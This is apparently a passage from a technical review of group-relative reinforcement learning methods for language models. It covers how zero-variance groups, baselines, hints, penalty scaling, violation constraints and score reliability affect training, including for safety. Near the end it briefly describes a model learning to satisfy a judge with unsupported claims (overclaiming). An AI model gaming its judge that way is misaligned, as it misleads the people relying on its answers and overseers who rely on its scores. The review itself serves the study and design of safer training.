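The most successful method replaced two of the eight answers with wrong ones, which the model wrote after the program added an instruction to give an incorrect solution. The other six answers were correct, so each correct answer had a standardised advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The average score rose from 38.7 to 41.2 for the larger model and from 28.9 to 31.5 for the smaller one. It also rose, from 38.0 to 39.8, when the model had mastered only 40% of the training problems.

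The quality of the mistakes affected the score. When Yang and colleagues took a correct solution and changed only its final answer, so that the penalty fell mostly on sound reasoning, the larger model scored 33.4. It scored 37.3 when they gave the model the start of a solution and had it continue towards a chosen wrong answer. All three versions give the group the same mixture of rewards, so the gain must come from the content of the wrong answers and not from the restored advantages.

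These deliberate mistakes show the model something to avoid, which is useful when it already knows the right answer but would not help a model that always fails. None of the eight tests measures safety or honesty, so it is unknown whether a model that reliably refuses harmful requests would benefit from writing unsafe answers that training then penalises.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, take the direction of the push from the checker and its size from the model. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Variance Prompts (RL-ZVP), treats mixed groups as GRPO does. In silent groups, it gives each token its own advantage, based on the entropy H of the model's prediction at that point. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and higher when several tokens are plausible. With a scaling factor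 α, the advantages are

all correct: α × H

all wrong: −α × (highest H in the answer − H)

A token chosen from two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69, and one that the model was 99% sure of has an entropy of 0.06. In a group where every answer is correct, the uncertain token gets about 12 times the reinforcement of the confident one. In a group where every answer is wrong, if 0.69 is the highest entropy in the answer, the uncertain token gets no penalty and the confident one gets −0.64α. Le et al. want to reinforce decisions that lead to correct reasoning without discouraging the model from trying other paths at the same points after a failure.

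Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 31.1% with GRPO to 33.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 49.9% to 55.1% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Dynamic sampling, which refills the batch with mixed groups, reached 32.9% and 49.6%, even though it used roughly three to five times as many answers.

RL-ZVP restores a fixed standard through the sign of the advantage, which depends on whether the answer passed and not on the other answers. The entropy shows where the model was uncertain, but not which option would have been right. If a model confidently complies with a harmful request, the method penalises its most confident tokens most, and the probability taken from them may shift to another way of complying. Le and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

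A related method, EP-GRPO, compares the trained model's probability for each token with the reference model's. When a group gives no relative signal, Yu and colleagues take the sign from the raw reward. A wrong answer gets its strongest penalty at tokens where the model has become more certain than the reference, and a slight reward at tokens where it has become less certain. This favours moving away from the reference model's mistakes but, again, doesn't identify a better answer. This method, too, was tested on mathematics.

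### Remembering how well the model usually does

A baseline can also come from the model's past answers to the prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO; Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt and samples only one new answer per update.

1. Before training, the program samples eight answers to each prompt. The share that is correct becomes the first estimate.
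2. In each update, it samples one answer to each chosen prompt and subtracts the current estimate from the reward to get the advantage.
3. It then adds the new result to the estimate. Older results count for less, especially if the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt.
4. It standardises the advantages over the whole batch, which divides every prompt's advantage by the same number.

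For example, let the first estimate be 0.25 with the weight of eight results, and let old results lose an eighth of their weight at each update. A correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and raises the estimate to 0.34. A wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and lowers it to 0.22. (These are the advantages before the batch standardisation.)

With a memory, a failure is penalized even if the group contains no successful answer. But the memory records the model's usual performance, not the developer's standard, so if the model in the example keeps failing, the penalty shrinks to 0.09 after eight failures and 0.02 after twenty. A perfect critic has the same limit because it predicts a reward of zero for a prompt the model always fails, which gives each failure an advantage of zero.

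A baseline estimated from a prompt's past rewards is more useful when a model gets worse. Suppose the model used to answer a prompt safely 95% of the time, and an update on other prompts has made its answers always unsafe. In GRPO, all eight sampled answers get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and provide no signal to correct the model. With a baseline of 0.95, the first unsafe answers get advantages close to −0.95, so training begins to correct the model before the baseline falls to match its new behavior.

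SPO's prompt sampling partly works against this. It samples each prompt in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the estimated success rate, so it samples a prompt with an estimate of 0.5 11 times as often as one at 0 or 1. Damage to a mastered behaviour may therefore go unnoticed for some time, though the added 0.05 ensures that SPO eventually samples the prompt again.

In tests on an eight-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, SPO averaged 56.0% accuracy per attempt across five mathematics competitions, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The gain was larger for the most common answer among 32 attempts, which was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. Accuracy per attempt improved strikingly little, given that between 60% and over 80% of GRPO's samples were in silent groups. This small gain fits the earlier result that silent groups do not bias the average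 update.

The method should be faster for agents, because a finished attempt does not have to wait for the rest of its group. In a simulation, Xu and Ding filled a batch of 24 attempts in 112 seconds, compared with 486 seconds using groups. They started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish, which could favour short attempts in real training. *SPO++* (2026) adapts the running estimate to training in which attempts finish at different times. It fixes the baseline when an attempt starts and credits the result to the version of the model that produced it.

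A simpler option is to subtract the average reward of the whole batch. If 70% of the answers in a batch are safe, every answer in an all-unsafe group gets −0.7 and every answer in an all-safe group gets +0.3. This is close to a fixed baseline, so the average direction for each prompt stays the same. The noise depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty.

A critic can also apply what it learns from one prompt to others, which separate estimates for each prompt cannot do. Nan and colleagues found that PPO with a critic stayed within one point of GRPO in accuracy per attempt on all three mathematics tests. On honesty, Bereket and Leskovec found that PPO was well calibrated, but so was GRPO when it did not divide by the standard deviation. Neither result suggests that replacing the group mean with a better prediction does much to restore a fixed standard.

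### Giving the model part of a solution

Hints can produce successful attempts at problems the model never solves on its own, which the other baselines cannot do. *POPE* (2026), short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, takes a known solution and finds a short opening from which the model can succeed at least once. The model reads the problem and this opening, then writes the rest. Training rewards only the continuation and does not make the model imitate the opening.

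Giving the model part of a solution can help a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts, so only 5% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. If it receives the first six steps, it succeeds 13% of the time, and 67% of groups are mixed. The model can then learn the last four steps from its own successes and failures.

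The model must eventually solve the problem without help, so *POPE* trains on equal numbers of problems with and without a partial solution. It reports that models gradually learn to solve the unaided versions of hard problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had failed to teach them. This transfer is essential because a higher success rate when the prompt includes a partial solution does not guarantee progress on the original problem.

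*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) instead takes its openings from the model's earlier successes. Its method, PrefixRL, samples many answers to hard problems, keeps the correct ones, and uses portions of them as starting points. Longer portions make a problem easier. Counting the compute used to find the solutions, PrefixRL reached a given training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, which imitated the same solutions before using reinforcement learning. PrefixRL's final reward was also three times as high.

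If a model would not produce a correct answer even in many thousands of attempts, the openings must come from elsewhere. *Reuse your FLOPs* reports that solutions from a different family of models also worked. A person or a stronger model could also supply the openings, but the developer would then need to know in advance what a good solution looks like.

Both papers test hard reasoning problems. The nearest equivalents in safety training are the safe reference answers in Beacon and the refusal instruction in ThinkSafe, which also give the model content it would rarely produce by itself. The transfer problem applies to safety training too. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a standing safety instruction and found almost no improvement once they removed the instruction. A trainer who uses hints for safety should therefore include prompts without hints in training and judge the result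 only on those prompts.

### How a penalty loses its price

Another way to enforce a standard is to penalise the model for breaking it. The penalty is easy to add to the reward, but standardisation can remove the effect of its size. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, encountered this problem while training a model that can zoom in on parts of an image. They wanted it to zoom only when doing so helped, so they applied a penalty, or "rent", of 0.05 for each zoom that was not both needed and used.

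Suppose all eight answers are correct, and four use one unnecessary zoom while the other four use none. The table shows the advantages of the answers with the zoom. The answers without it have the same values with a plus sign.

| Rent per unnecessary zoom | Total reward standardised | Rent only mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −1 | −0.0005 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −0.025 |
| 0.50 | −1 | −0.25 |

Peng and colleagues prove the general result. When every answer in a group is correct and the answers differ only in the number of unnecessary zooms, the size of the penalty per zoom cancels out of the standardised advantage.

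The effect of the penalty also varies from group to group. If four answers are correct and four are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a penalty of 0.05 for zooming lowers an answer's advantage by about 0.1. In the all-correct group above, the same penalty lowers it by 2 relative to an answer that doesn't zoom, which is 20 times as much. So as the model improves and more groups become all correct, a penalty that was mild at first can become the main thing the model learns from.

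Safety penalties can lose their size in the same way that penalties for false answers did when users stated a target accuracy. A judge might deduct 0.05 for a slight exaggeration and 5 for dangerous advice because the developer considers the advice a hundred times worse. The rewards preserve that difference only if both faults occur in the same group.

Peng et al. compute separate advantages for correctness and for a penalty on zooming, then add them. They standardise the correctness reward but only mean-centre the penalty, so the penalty keeps its original scale. They also set a minimum for the standard deviation of correctness and ignore the penalty when every answer is wrong. The model can zoom at most six times, so the total penalty is at most 0.3, and a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

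With this method, the model averaged 76.1% on seven image tests and used 1.78 zooms per question on one of them. When the researchers standardised the total reward instead, it averaged 64.5%, slightly below the 65.0% it had before reinforcement learning, and used 0.78 zooms per question on that test. Too much pressure against zooming is a plausible cause, but the second version also lacked the minimum standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of losing the fixed penalty for each zoom.

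A penalty for unnecessary zooms is informative because it applies to particular actions. An answer without the zoom gives the model an example of what to do instead. If every answer in the group contains one unnecessary zoom, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out when they are compared.

### Scoring several goals separately

Standardising each reward separately also preserves the difference between winning on one goal and winning on two. If the program instead adds up the rewards and standardises the total, the better answer in a group of two gets +1 in both cases. *GDPO* (2026), or Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardises each reward first and then adds the results, as *MO-GRPO* does, so an answer gets +1 for winning on one goal and +2 for winning on both. A final standardisation over the whole batch keeps this difference while preventing the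 total from growing with the number of goals.

*GDPO* improved both correctness and format more than GRPO did when training models to call software tools. But it does not restore a penalty's fixed size, so a developer has to set the relative importance of safety with a weight applied after standardisation. If all the responses in a group have the same safety score, no weight can give that group a safety signal. These limits are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that GDPO did not improve on GRPO in safety training.

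### Limiting how often the model may break a rule

Choosing the right weight is difficult, so constrained training adjusts it automatically. The developer sets a maximum violation rate, and the program increases the penalty's weight while the model exceeds that rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this.

1. The program samples a group of answers or actions. It records the task reward and, for each rule, a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.
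2. It standardises the reward and each cost separately within the group.
3. It multiplies each by its current weight, called a multiplier, and subtracts the costs from the reward.
4. After the update, it compares the violation rate over the whole batch with the limit. It raises the rule's multiplier if the rate is too high and lowers it if the rate is below the limit.

If 20% of answers break a rule whose limit is 1%, the multiplier rises in proportion to the 19-percentage-point excess. The limit is a fixed standard, and subtracting the group mean does not remove it because the program compares the limit with the violation rate of the whole batch.

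The order of the second and third steps matters. For example, a group might have three successes that follow the rule, one success that breaks it and four failures that follow it, with the reward and the cost each multiplied by 0.5.

| Answers | Combined first, then standardised | Standardised first, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, rule followed | +1.29 | +0.69 |
| 1 success, rule broken | −0.77 | −0.82 |
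| 4 failures, rule followed | −0.77 | −0.31 |

Standardising the parts before combining them gives a rare violation extra weight, so in this example it counts for more than a failed task. Combining them first gives the violation and the failed task the same advantage. It also makes the size of every part depend on all the multipliers, because the parts share one standard deviation. Girgis et al. found that raising one multiplier could therefore change the influence of the others in unintended ways.

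The method was tested on a three-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. The rules, each with a target of 99% compliance, included avoiding collisions that were the car's fault and staying on the drivable area. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
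| GRPO, any violation makes the reward zero | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| GRPO, fixed weights chosen from the model's behaviour | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| PPO with a critic and the same limits | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |

Adjustable penalties worked much better than fixed weights or a reward that drops to zero at any violation. The all-or-nothing reward gives the same zero to a nearly acceptable plan and a terrible one, even though it looks like the most faithful version of a floor. Constrained GRPO still missed both targets in the table. PPO came closer on collisions and scored slightly higher overall in a harder set of artificial scenes, 0.536 against 0.516.

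A violation limit also permits some violations, unlike a rule that every answer must meet. In a simpler grid experiment with limits of 1%, the version that standardised first let violations rise towards the limit, while the other version kept them near zero. Girgis and colleagues consider the first version better because it makes good use of the permitted violations. That makes sense for battery drain, one of the quantities limited in that experiment, but a developer who wants no dangerous answers would prefer the second version.

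Constraints can also keep a model from sacrificing a standard to meet an easier goal. When the researchers rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for short answers to school word problems and made correctness a constraint, it answered 88.7% correctly. With GDPO, the answers were about half as long, but only 76.8% were correct. PPO with the same constraints reached 89.1%, so the constraint seems to matter more here than the group comparison.

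However, Constrained GRPO cannot teach a safe answer from a group that contains none. If all eight answers break a rule, their standardised costs are zero. The violations still count towards the batch rate, so the multiplier rises, but the penalty in that group stays at zero. The heavier penalty acts only in groups where some answers follow the rule and others break it. The safer behaviour may then spread to the other prompts, or training may give too little weight to the task reward while those prompts stay unsafe.

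*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robots with separately standardised rewards and safety costs, and raises the penalty when the average cost exceeds a fixed limit. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives SAFETY-GRPO, whose reward is the negative sum of the costs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. If advantages were standardised and there were only one cost, its weight would cancel, so adjusting it would have no effect. With several costs, only the ratios between the weights would matter. The accuracy gains the paper reports are for other variants, so they provide no evidence about safety.

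### Trusting some scores less

A fixed standard can also apply to the scores themselves. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every answer two scores and reduces its influence if they disagree. This matters for honesty because a model can learn to satisfy a judge with claims that the evidence does not support.

If one answer in a group of eight gets a high but suspicious score and the other seven get equal lower ones, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38. Reducing the suspicious answer's advantage afterwards doesn't change theirs, because its score has already raised the mean. STAR-GRPO gives doubtful scores less weight when it computes the baseline. If the suspicious answer has a reliability of 0.1, the advantages of the other seven are at most about 0.014 in magnitude.

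The method also multiplies every advantage in the group by the group's average reliability. If all eight scores have a reliability of 0.2, the advantages are a fifth as large as they would be with full reliability. Relative weights alone could not do this, because eight equal weights are the same after normalisation whether the scores are all trustworthy or all doubtful.

In a medical reasoning study, a training judge scored answers with a rubric and a second judge scored them without one. A third judge, not used in training, gave the final scores, which rose on average from 0.271 to 0.317. The rate of overclaiming fell from 24.6% to 22.0%. This is one of the few tests of such a remedy on something close to honesty, but the reduction in overclaiming is small. The second judge helps determine which scores to trust, but if every answer overclaims and both judges give them all the same score,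 the group still provides no signal for a more careful answer.
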